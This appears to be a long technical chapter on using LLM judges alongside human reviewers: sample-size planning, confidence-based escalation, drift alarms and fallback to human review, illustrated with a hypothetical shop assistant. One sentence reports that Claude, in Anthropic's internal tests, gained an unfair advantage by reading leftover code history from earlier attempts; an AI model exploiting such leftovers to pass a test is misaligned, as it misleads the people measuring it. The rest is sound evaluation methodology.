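Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this approach into a rule for planning a review. The team first decides how many human reviews it would want if it had no scorer, say 200, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points at a pass rate of 85%. It then needs R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the automated scores explain. R² is 1 if the scores predict the ratings perfectly and 0 if they are no help. Rearranged, Kim's formula is

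reviews needed = T × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × T / N),

where T is the target of 200 and N is the total number of outputs the scorer judges, including the reviewed ones.

With an R² of 0.70 and 2,000 automated scores, the formula gives 200 × 0.30 / (1 − 0.07), or 65 reviews. At the shop's prices, 65 reviews and 2,000 scores cost $300, compared with $800 for 200 reviews. With only 400 automated scores, the team needs 93 reviews. Each additional score reduces the number of reviews by less, and that number never falls below 200 × 0.30 = 60.

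A fixed percentage, like the 2% audit in the break-even example, is therefore a poor way to set the number of reviews. For the same precision, the team needs 65 reviews for 2,000 outputs but only 61 for 20,000.

The number of human reviews saved depends heavily on the scorer. The shop's current scorer has an R² of only about 0.11, so the shop would still need 181 reviews. A scorer that just met the shop's limits would have an R² of about 0.53 and reduce that number to 100.

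Kim notes that the plan fails if a pilot study overestimates R². Suppose a team plans for an R² of 0.70 and does 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.50. Its estimate will be about as precise as one from 126 human reviews, not 200, and the margin of error will be about 6 points instead of 5. The team will see this if it calculates the interval from the new data. Planning with a lower R² than the pilot estimate is safer.

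To combine several judges, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide the human labels among choosing the judges, fitting the rule that combines their verdicts, and checking the result. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 different combinations of verdicts, so 100 labels are too few to learn what each combination means. Across four benchmarks and five label budgets, simple combination rules had lower error than a table with a separate entry for every combination in 16 of 20 cases, though the difference was clear in only 11. A team with few labels should start with one judge or a simple average of several judges' verdicts.

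### The factor-of-two limit

In the formula for large N, an automated scorer reduces the number of human reviews needed by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − R²). *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can exceed this factor unless it also uses information about the individual questions.

They then consider a judge that is no better than the model it scores, meaning that it agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the model gives a good answer. They prove that R² is then at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Bad answers are hard to identify when the judge's mistakes are at least as common as bad answers.

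The shop's scorer is exactly at this boundary, because it agrees with reviewers on 85% of answers and the assistant gets 85% right. Its actual saving is about 11%, well short of half. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving, since a scorer that passes every answer would also agree with reviewers on 85% of answers and save nothing.

Kim's example, which cuts 200 reviews to 60 (a factor of 3.3), is consistent with this limit. Both papers use the same formula, but Kim assumes an R² of 0.70, which is possible only when the judge is more accurate than the model it scores. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the saving is at most a factor of 2/ε. A factor of 3.3 therefore requires ε to be 0.6 or less. The shop's assistant gets 15% of answers wrong, so the judge could disagree with reviewers on at most 9% of answers.

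Even 9% might not be enough, since the limit is a best case. A scorer that caught 85% of bad answers and rejected 2% of good ones would have an R² of about 0.71 and disagree with reviewers on only 4% of answers.

Such a judge is plausible when checking an answer is much easier than writing it. For example, a judge given the refund policy and the order record may make far fewer mistakes than an assistant that has to look both up during a conversation. The limit matters most for new frontier models, because the available judges are usually no better than the model under test.

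In published tests, automated scores have mostly reduced the need for human labels only slightly. Dorner and colleagues tested judges from 2023 and 2024 and found that pass-or-fail scores cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. In Lyu and Thompson's study, even recalibrated judges explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, which would replace at most 17 reviews out of 200. Each answer had only one worker's rating, so differences between workers probably caused some of the unexplained variation. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, added 5,000 scores from GPT-4o-mini to 200 human labels. This narrowed the interval from 0.094 to 0.080, about as much as 76 more human labels would have.

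Newer models don't remove the problem. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 56 pairs. After Rogan and Gladen's correction, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs. The largest reduction was by a factor of 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as human review alone. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no judge reduced the number of labels needed. PPI++ would have avoided the large increases, since it can give a poor judge almost no weight.

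These calculations also leave out the cost of finding enough bad outputs to measure specificity.

### Which outputs to review

A scorer may predict human ratings well for one type of output and badly for another. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement (weighted kappa) between experts and LLM judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. It makes sense to do more of the human reviews where the scorer is less reliable.

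In Kim's example, there are 500 outputs of each of two types, and the scorer's R² is 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. To match the precision of 200 human reviews, the team needs at least 94 reviews, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. With a poor split that favors the type the scorer predicts well, it needs 195 reviews, 150 of the first type and 45 of the second.

Reviewing both types at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, though, only seven more than the best split. Kim found that the best split saved at most 12.9% over equal rates, when R² was 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. A team that doesn't know its R² for each type can sample every type at the same rate and lose little.

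The general rule is to make the number of reviews for each type proportional to

number of outputs × standard deviation of human ratings × √(1 − R²).

Suppose the shop has 800 answers about order tracking, of which 90% are good, and 200 about refunds, of which 55% are good. If R² is 0.7 for order tracking and 0.2 for refunds, the shop should use about 40 of every 100 reviews for refunds, although refunds make up a fifth of the answers. It then calculates a corrected pass rate for each type and weights the two rates by 800 and 200. Leaving out the weights would understate the assistant's overall pass rate.

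Giving every group the same number of reviews adds more error when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated reviewing 200 of them. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.41 with the best possible split. A plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points.

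The proportional sample needed no LLM judge and still did better than a plain random one. It worked even though most of the models were overconfident, because it used confidence only to form the groups, and people decided which answers were correct. Grouping answers is cheap, so the shop could try it before paying for a better scorer.

### Supplementing reviewers instead of replacing them

Kim argues for treating human ratings as the main measurement and automated scores as extra information. Under this approach, reviewers keep scoring a random sample of every important batch. Teams often instead test an automated judge against human ratings once, then discard those ratings and rely on the judge alone.

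Correcting the automated scores with a human-labelled sample protects the team from changes in the scorer. If a provider updates the judge's model and makes it more lenient, the new error shows up when its scores are compared with the human labels, and the correction removes it on average. The interval gets wider if the new judge is less accurate, but the estimate stays centred on the rate that reviewers would have found. A team that has replaced its reviewers would report the higher pass rate as an improvement.

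A scorer can also supplement human reviewers before it is good enough to replace them. The shop's current scorer would save 19 reviews out of 200, worth $76, but scoring 2,000 answers costs $40. The net saving of $36 hardly justifies maintaining it. A scorer with an R² of 0.70 would save a net $500 per release, and humans would still check every release.

For a team that tests 40 changes a day, 65 human reviews per change would cost more than $10,000 daily. Raw automated scores are sensible for finding large drops between small changes. The team can save human reviews for major releases, model changes and any pass rate it gives to customers or regulators. Kim accepts replacing human reviewers entirely for low-stakes work with clear criteria, but not for judgments about safety or mental health.

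Both corrections estimate what the reviewers would have said, so they also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes. If the shop's managers all overlook that some replies leave out the return postage, those replies will count as good in the corrected pass rate.

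## Sending single outputs to a person when the scorer is unsure

A corrected pass rate describes a whole batch, but it doesn't show which outputs the scorer got wrong. A team needs to know this if it acts on each verdict, for instance by holding back failed answers before customers see them. Escalation helps by sending doubtful outputs to a human reviewer. The scorer gives each output a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The team accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise the reviewer judges the output. Coverage is the share of outputs for which the team accepts the scorer's verdict without review.

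### Where the confidence comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the judge for one. A team can also read the probability that the model assigned to the word "pass" or "fail" in its verdict, if the provider reveals it, or ask the judge several times and see how far the verdicts agree. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) proposed a version of this last approach, called simulated annotators, in *Trust or Escalate*. The judge gives five verdicts, each after seeing five examples of a different person's past choices, and the method averages the resulting probabilities.

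The comparison of these methods used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, as the judge choosing the better of two answers. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and how often it is right. The last column gives the chance that the judge is more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
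|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 21.5 points | 55% |
| Token probability | 21.7 points | 64% |
| Simulated annotators | 9.5 points | 72% |

Replacing the people's choices with random ones worked almost as well, with an error of 11.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking several times with different examples rather than from imitating particular people.

When a judge model states 90% confidence, it generates that number as text rather than calculating it from its past accuracy. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description revealed nothing about the weighting, but 15 when the description allowed almost perfect predictions. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested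 four open models on three benchmarks and found that stated confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones only 45% to 50% of the time.

Stated confidence can still help when combined with other signals. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict when an LLM would make a mistake in content moderation. Leaving out stated confidence raised their measure of cost by roughly 5% to 15%. They also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made the LLMs more confident and their confidence less accurate. A team that asks for reasons before the verdict should therefore check how this affects its threshold.

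The threshold may also need to differ between languages. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence had a calibration error 13 points higher than token probability did in African languages, but the two had about the same error in English.

### Calibrating the threshold

Accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85 does not ensure 85% agreement with people. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried this rule on 1,000 random splits of each of four datasets. Agreement never reached 85% on two of them, AlpacaEval and HH-RLHF, and reached it in at most 36% of splits on the others.

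Jung and colleagues instead choose the threshold with a human-labelled set, as follows.

1. The team chooses a target, say 90% agreement, and how sure it wants to be of meeting it, say 95%.
2. Reviewers and the judge score the same random outputs (500 in most of the experiments), and the judge's confidence is kept with each verdict.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the team counts the disagreements among the outputs the judge would accept and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
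4. If the bound is no higher than 10%, the team tries the next lower threshold. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound is the largest rate R for which

P(k or fewer disagreements among n outputs, if the true rate is R) ≥ 5%.

The shop might get these invented results from 500 answers.

| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
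|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 10.6% |

The shop would keep the threshold at 0.90 and escalate 40% of its answers. At 0.80, the true disagreement rate could be above 10%, even though the observed rate looks good enough. With 15 disagreements among 300 answers, the shop can promise 90% agreement but not 95%, even though the observed agreement is exactly 95%. To promise 95%, it would need no more than eight disagreements.

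The fixed order matters because choosing freely among many thresholds, like choosing among many prompts, would favor those that did well by chance. Allowing for sampling error also matters. On Chatbot Arena conversations, with a target of 85%, the full procedure met its target in 91% of 1,000 runs, in line with its 90% guarantee. Using GPT-4 and the observed rate alone met it in only 54%.

Jin and colleagues got worse results from the same procedure. On HH-RLHF, it met the 85% target in 47% of runs with one set of judges and 37% with another. Training a separate model to estimate confidence raised these figures to 52% and 43%, still far short of 90%. They attribute this to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement, but that explanation seems incomplete. For a single judge, testing thresholds in a fixed order should limit how often the procedure misses the target, however irregular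 the scores are, and irregular scores should only reduce coverage. Differences between the calibration and test data might be part of the reason. Whatever the cause, a team should test its chosen threshold on fresh labelled outputs before relying on it.

High agreement can hide missed faults here too. If only 20 of the shop's 300 accepted answers were bad, the judge could have passed 15 of them and still met the agreement target. The shop should therefore set a stricter target for accepted passes alone, such as at most 2% bad. Showing this takes about 150 accepted passes with no errors, or more if there are some.

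### From a cheap judge to a stronger one

If one judge is unsure of an output, the output can go to a stronger judge before it goes to a person. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, each with its own calibrated threshold. In the Chatbot Arena test, the three models together decided 63% of the comparisons, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions.

The savings depend on how the team measures confidence. The chain cost about two thirds as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item when each judge used one prompt, but 2.8 times as much with five simulated annotators, which raised coverage only from 61% to 63%. Human review is usually the larger cost, so a stronger judge is worth using mainly if it leaves fewer outputs for people to review.

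### Pairs, missing evidence and longer lists

Order bias can make a judge confident in a pairwise verdict for the wrong reason. SCOPE runs the judge on both orders and averages the probabilities. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65%, and the pair will probably go to a person. With an error limit of 10%, the average error among accepted verdicts was 9.7% to 9.9%, compared with 12% to 27% when the judges decided every pair.

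SCOPE's calibration rule is more lenient. At a 10% limit, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 points, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1. The shop's 0.80 threshold scores 368 × 0.1 − 32 × 0.9 = 8, so it would pass. The rule is more lenient because SCOPE limits the average error over many possible calibrations, while Jung and colleagues limit the chance that any one calibration fails. A team that calibrates once and then relies on the result for months should prefer Jung and colleagues' stricter rule. SCOPE also needs token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal.

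Sometimes a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an unsure judge search the web and decide again before abstaining. With an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of answers one judge settled from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and another's share from 40% to 85% on the harder HotpotQA. Average error stayed within the limit for every combination of judge, model and dataset. But 20% is a lenient limit, and at 5% no judge settled more than 21% of any dataset. The main results also depend on a small language model, which decided what counted as an error by comparing answers with reference answers. The shop's judge could also look up the order record when it is unsure, which is much cheaper than asking a reviewer to do it.

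Choosing the best of ten answers is harder than choosing between two. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first make a shortlist that should contain people's favourite 90% of the time. The judge then either abstains or picks from the shortlist with a 90% accuracy target, which makes the overall target 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, this method met the overall target in 95% to 97% of runs, and the judge picked an answer in 64% to 72% of cases. Choosing directly from all ten met the target in 72% to 79% of runs, with an answer picked in 50% to 58% of cases. The 81% guarantee assumes that the shortlist doesn't get less reliable as the judge gets more confident. This held in their tests but may not hold elsewhere.

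### How much work reaches the reviewers

If a product handles 10,000 outputs a day and escalates 30% of them, reviewers get 3,000. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 100 hours a day, or about 17 people reading for six hours each. At $30 an hour, that costs $3,000 a day. Two minutes is probably too low an estimate, since difficult outputs may well take longer than average.

An escalation rate of 30% is realistic. On a collection of English texts for moderation, simple rules based on token probabilities escalated 28% to 39% of items for six of the seven models that Bachar and colleagues tested. Their trained predictor escalated 16% to 26%. The rate rises quickly as the error limit gets stricter. In SCOPE, Llama 3.1 70B settled 54% of MT-Bench pairs with an error limit of 10%, but only 7% with a limit of 5%. If the other 93% went to a person, 10,000 outputs would take 310 hours of review.

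Costs give another way to set the threshold. Reviewing an output is worthwhile if

chance that the verdict is wrong > cost of a review / cost of a wrong verdict.

If a review costs the shop $1 and a wrong verdict costs $10, the shop should send a person any answer where the scorer's verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This requires the scorer's confidence to be calibrated, so that verdicts given a 10% chance of error are wrong about 10% of the time.

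Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error, which leaves little room for savings. They report that their method cut the cost of using GPT-4o mini from $127, when nobody checked its verdicts, to $38. But their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by leaving out the cost of the error and then also subtracting it from the total. Counting each review and each missed error once gives a total of roughly $120. Their predictor is still much better than the simple rules, which would have cost more than having no reviewers.

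A team with too few reviewers must choose which doubtful outputs to read. Two people reading for six hours each can handle 360 outputs, so the backlog would grow if 3,000 arrived each day. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of error, the harm an error could do, whether a reviewer can fix it and what the review costs. The shop might put a doubtful refund promise ahead of a doubtful apology. It could also reduce the backlog by giving the judge better evidence. Quietly lowering the threshold would clear the queue too, but the shop would no longer meet the level of agreement it promised.

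### When the scorer is confident and wrong

Escalation can't catch an error that the scorer makes with high confidence. If the shop moves its returns department and forgets to update the judge's prompt, the judge will pass every answer that gives the old address with high confidence, and none of these answers will reach a stronger judge or a person.

A stronger judge might not catch a scorer's confident errors even if it were given them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gave three larger LLMs 83 cases that a small specialised judge had confidently got wrong, and their median verdict repeated the wrong answer in 82. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were unrelated.

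The remedy is to have reviewers score a random sample of the accepted outputs, regardless of the scorer's confidence. Checking 100 a day takes a little over three hours. If a fault affects 1% of accepted outputs, one day's sample has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty output, and three days' samples have a 95% chance. The reviewers need up-to-date information of their own, or they will accept the old address too.

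The audit is also necessary for an honest pass rate, because escalated outputs are not a random sample. Say the scorer accepts 70% of the shop's answers and passes 95% of those, and the audit shows that this is three points too generous. Reviewers pass 70% of the escalated answers. The overall pass rate is then

0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 85.4%.

The escalated answers alone would suggest 70%, and the scorer's accepted verdicts alone would suggest 95%.

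### Doubt about an answer and disagreement among people

An automated judge may give an answer a 50% chance of passing because it is unable to predict what reviewers would say, or because it correctly predicts that they would split evenly. One more human verdict is very useful in the first case, but in the second it only adds one person's opinion.

Scorers are often unsure about the same outputs that people disagree on. When Jung and colleagues asked several people about the same comparisons, an average of 90% chose the majority answer where the judge had been confident enough to decide, and 82% where it had abstained. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) likewise found that models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about among themselves. But the link can be weak. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), which used images,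 found a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement.

Lail separates the two with a formula:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + the judge's ignorance of their views.

More labels reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. He tested this on sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled, and the judge had to predict how the labels would divide. Sending people the 10% of items with the most uncertainty from ignorance removed 83% more error than sending them the 10% with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well, so a team may not need the statistical model.

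Bachar and colleagues offer a more practical method, in which models can answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the policy doesn't cover the case, instead of having to choose yes or no. If the shop's judge can't determine when a customer bought her kettle, a reviewer can look up the order. If a customer asks for a refund on day 31 and the policy says nothing about exceptions, the question should go to whoever is responsible for the policy. Until that person decides, several reviewers can score such answers and record how they split. Once the rule is in the rubric, the judge can score most of these cases without a reviewer.

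## Returning to human review when a baseline is missed

Escalation handles one doubtful output at a time, so it doesn't help when the assistant's overall pass rate drops or the scorer stops agreeing with reviewers. The team then needs a fallback, in which people take back a release decision or a whole scoring task. To decide when to fall back, the team compares current results with baselines for the assistant's score and for the scorer's agreement with reviewers on the audit sample. It needs the second baseline because a scorer that has become more lenient can hide a drop in quality.

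### Setting the two baselines

A language model can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so a single run is a poor baseline. The team should run the released version on its test set several times and record the average and the spread. Each run has to start from a clean state. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left from earlier attempts.

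The team also has to use the same definition of success throughout. An agent that completes a task 75% of the time will complete it three times in a row only 42% of the time, so a baseline for average success can't be compared with a later figure that counts only tasks passed on every run.

A team should keep its baseline fixed until it has a reason to change it. Anthropic (2026) reports in *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* that its data-analysis agent fell from about 95% to 65% accuracy on internal tests in a month, as the company's data changed daily and the agent's written instructions went out of date. The decline averaged a point a day, so comparing each day with the day before would have shown almost no change. Anthropic now stores every test result with the version of the model and instructions that produced it. It also advises tying each test to a fixed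 snapshot of the data so that the correct answer can't change.

For the scorer's baseline, Netflix has a rule with actual numbers. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a judge that checks short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, at least three people score each of about 300 explanations, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The team then measures how well the judge and each person match the majority. It gets an alert if

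judge's result < average reviewer's result − 2 × standard deviation of the reviewers' results.

The rule applies to three measures: the share of bad explanations the judge rejects, the share of good ones it accepts, and the share of bad ones it rejects for the same reason people do. Netflix also applies it separately to newly added titles, where the judge is most likely to be given unfamiliar material.

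This limit adapts to difficulty. In a week of hard cases, reviewers disagree more, so the judge can make more mistakes without causing an alert. But one careless reviewer also lowers the limit. If three reviewers score 95%, 93% and 91%, the judge needs 89%. If the third reviewer scores 75% instead, the judge needs only 66%. A team that copies this rule should add a fixed minimum.

The audit also has to be large enough to detect a drop in agreement. If the shop audits 2% of 400 answers a day, it gets 56 human verdicts a week. Suppose the scorer normally agrees with reviewers on 94% of answers. With 56 verdicts, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is 3.2 percentage points, so a drop to 90% could go unnoticed for weeks. With 300 verdicts, the standard error is 1.4 points.

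### False alarms and late alarms

Suppose the shop now has a better scorer, which meets its limits and passes 90% of the 400 answers it scores each day. The standard error of the daily pass rate is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 points.

An alarm threshold of 87% is two standard errors below the baseline. If nothing is wrong, the score will still fall below it by chance on about 2.3% of days, or eight times a year. Each false alarm takes up reviewers' time, and after a few, people may stop taking the alarm seriously.

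The shop could wait for two low days in a row. False alarms would then come about once in five years, but real problems would take longer to notice. If the pass rate really falls to 87%, each day has an even chance of being below the limit, so the first low day comes after two days on average, and two low days in a row after six.

Manufacturers often use a stricter limit of three standard errors, which here would be 85.5%. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a study of factory monitoring, gives the chance of a false alarm under this rule as 0.27% per sample, or about one in 370. That figure includes alarms in both directions, so the chance of a false alarm from a low result is half as large. This table compares the three rules for the shop.

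| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Average delay, fall to 88.5% | Fall to 87% | Fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day below 87% | 8 | 6 days | 2 days | 1.2 days |
| Two days in a row below 87% | 0.2 | 39 days | 6 days | 2.5 days |
| One day below 85.5% | 0.5 | 33 days | 5 days | 1.6 days |

A weekly average is better than any of these rules at finding a small drop without frequent false alarms. With 2,800 answers, it has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a limit of 88.9% would catch a fall to 88.5% in about three weeks out of four, with roughly one false alarm a year. The shop can use the daily rule for large drops and the weekly one for small ones.

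These figures assume that the baseline is exactly right. If the shop took its baseline from a single day, chance could easily make it 1.5 points too high. An alarm three points below it would then sound falsely 58 times a year. To allow for this, the shop has to combine the two sources of error:

standard error of the difference = √(daily standard error² + baseline standard error²).

With a one-day baseline this is 2.1 points, so the limit should be 4.2 points below the baseline. With a ten-day baseline, a limit 3.1 points below it is enough.

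The figures also assume that scores vary from day to day only because of sampling error. Real traffic varies too, since customers may ask different questions at weekends, for example. If the daily score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 87% alarm will go off falsely 42 times a year. The shop should therefore base its limit on the spread of scores over several normal weeks. An unusual weekend can also cause two low days in a row, so it helps to compare Saturdays with Saturdays.

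Checking more often makes false alarms more common. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a team that tests for a change in its judge after every new result, using a standard 5% significance test on recent results. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another, because the 5% risk applies to each check and each run included a couple of hundred checks.

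Li instead uses a method that stays valid however often the team looks. The judge keeps re-scoring answers that people have already labelled, and the method treats each result as a small bet that the judge has changed. To test for leniency, it starts with a stake of 1 and updates it:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (current gap − baseline gap)).

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li ran ten bets on the first dataset, one in each direction for each of five criteria, which limits the total risk of a false alarm to 10%. Two of the 60 runs without a change raised a false alarm.

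### Severe failures need a separate rule

The assistant might give one customer another customer's address. If this happens in one answer out of 10,000, it has no visible effect on the pass rate, so an alarm based on averages will never catch it. One confirmed case of such a failure should be enough to stop a release or switch off the feature. A person should confirm the case first, because most alarms about rare failures can be false, as Russell's team found with its judges for teachers' tools.

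To check that a rare failure is fixed, it makes more sense to reproduce it, find its cause and test the fix on many variations of the original conversation than to sample ordinary answers. With sampling, the shop would need about 30,000 answers without the failure to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. For the address, the shop could also add a code check that blocks any reply containing details from someone else's order.

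### Finding the cause of a miss

The team should first stop further releases. If the drop followed a release, it should also go back to the previous version while it investigates. AWS recommends blue-green deployment, in which the old version stays available next to the new one, so that switching back is quick.

To find out why the baseline was missed, the team then runs the scorer again on the old human-labelled set, which costs $6 for 300 answers at 2 cents each. Reviewers also score a fresh random sample of, say, 200 answers without seeing the scorer's results. The team mixes in about 50 answers from the old set to check that the reviewers haven't become stricter.

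| Cause | Scorer on the old set | Reviewers on fresh answers | Scorer and reviewers on fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant got worse | Same verdicts | Fewer passes | Agree as before |
| Scorer changed | Different verdicts | Same pass rate | Agree less |
| Scorer doesn't fit new inputs | Same verdicts | Higher, lower or the same | Agree less, mainly on new inputs |
| Inputs got harder | Same verdicts | Fewer passes | Agree as before |

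*PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge that stays the same can still lose agreement with people when users or policies change. It will do as well as before on the old set of answers, so reviewers have to score new ones too.

The table also can't show whether the assistant got worse or the inputs got harder. The shop needs to run the old and new versions on the same customer messages to find out. If both do badly on this month's messages and well on last month's, the inputs have changed.

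Using the same messages also makes small drops easier to confirm. A fresh sample of 200 human labels has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is too large to confirm a three-point drop. For example, reviewers might instead score both versions' answers to the same 200 messages and find that only the old version passes on ten, only the new version passes on two, and the verdicts match on the rest. The new version is then four points worse, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With different messages for each version, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the same four-point drop could easily be chance.

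If the labelled set is small, the team can miss a change in the judge and blame the wrong thing. In Li's experiments, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labelled answers, and the judge re-scoring one of them for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 labelled answers and one re-scoring for every 20 new outputs, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

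Li also simulated a judge that suddenly became much stricter. With the smaller labelled set, the method wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the drop set off the product alarm before the judge alarm. In a test with a real strict scoring prompt and the larger set, waiting for 300 more outputs before assigning a cause, instead of the original 50, cut wrong attributions from 29 to 10 in 120 runs on one dataset and from five to none on the other. At 400 answers a day, this wait would take the shop less than a day.

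Several causes can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming agent worse in spring 2026. A lower default reasoning time lasted from March 4 to April 7, a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning lasted from March 26 to April 10, and an instruction to write less lasted from April 16 to April 20. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, the company had trouble telling complaints from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems.

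The forgetting bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which most tests would not include. To find the effect of the instruction, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company immediately reverted the change. A team that records scores separately for each version, type of task and group of users has a better chance of telling such overlapping problems apart.

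### What people take over, and when they can stop

If the assistant got worse, the scorer still works and can keep running, so people take over only the decision to release. They should compare the repaired version with the last good one on the same 200 messages, and approve it if it is worse by no more than a margin set in advance. The team can automate release decisions again once the assistant has scored above the limit five days in a row. An assistant still at 87% would do that only 3% of the time, compared with 25% if the team required two days. The team also adds the faults that reviewers found to the test set.

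Sometimes the assistant gets worse even though the team has changed nothing. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes Anthropic's account of a faulty update to the software that runs its models. The update degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic reversed it. Under the two-day rule, the shop would take about 60 hours on average to notice a fall to 85%, and by then the incident would be over. For high-stakes answers, the shop needs a faster alarm or a second model it can switch to.

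If the scorer changed, the team can't base any release decision on its scores until the scorer is repaired. Until then, human reviewers score a random sample from each release. This may last only a day if a new model version caused the change and the old one is still available. Otherwise the team has to adjust the scorer's prompt and repeat the original admission test on answers that nobody used for the adjustment.

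That test needs about 60 bad answers. If 10% of answers are bad, the shop would have to review about 600 to find them. At eight minutes each, that takes 80 hours, or one week for two reviewers. The repaired scorer also needs a new baseline, because it may pass 88% of the same answers where the old one passed 90%. In the *PromptOps* experiments, adjusting the prompt could restore agreement, but the best time to adjust it depended on the judge and the costs.

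If the inputs changed, the team should first check whether only the mix of questions is different. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of order-tracking questions right and 70% of refund questions. When refunds make up a fifth of all questions, the pass rate is 90%. After Christmas they make up two fifths, and the pass rate falls to 85% although the assistant is no worse at either task. Weighting the two rates by the old mix gives 90% again, so there is no reason to hold back the release. However, the assistant's existing weakness on refund questions now affects more customers.

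New kinds of input need human review for longer. If the shop starts selling gift vouchers, for example, reviewers should score the answers about vouchers while the automated scorer keeps scoring the rest. Automated scoring can resume for voucher answers once the scorer passes a separate test on them and the shop has set a baseline for them.

### Published rules rarely give numbers

Netflix's rule for its judge is unusually specific, but it has had little use. The judge stayed within its limits during a five-week trial with tens of millions of users, so no alert occurred. After an alert, the team would adjust the judge's rubric, have people approve the new version and keep the old one in case they needed to restore it. Kong and colleagues have tested the automatic rubric adjustment only offline.

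The weekly human review found faults that don't necessarily change the agreement figures. These included comparisons between stand-up comedy shows that had similar labels but came from very different cultures, and explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing. When a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the written guidelines for both the reviewers and the judge.

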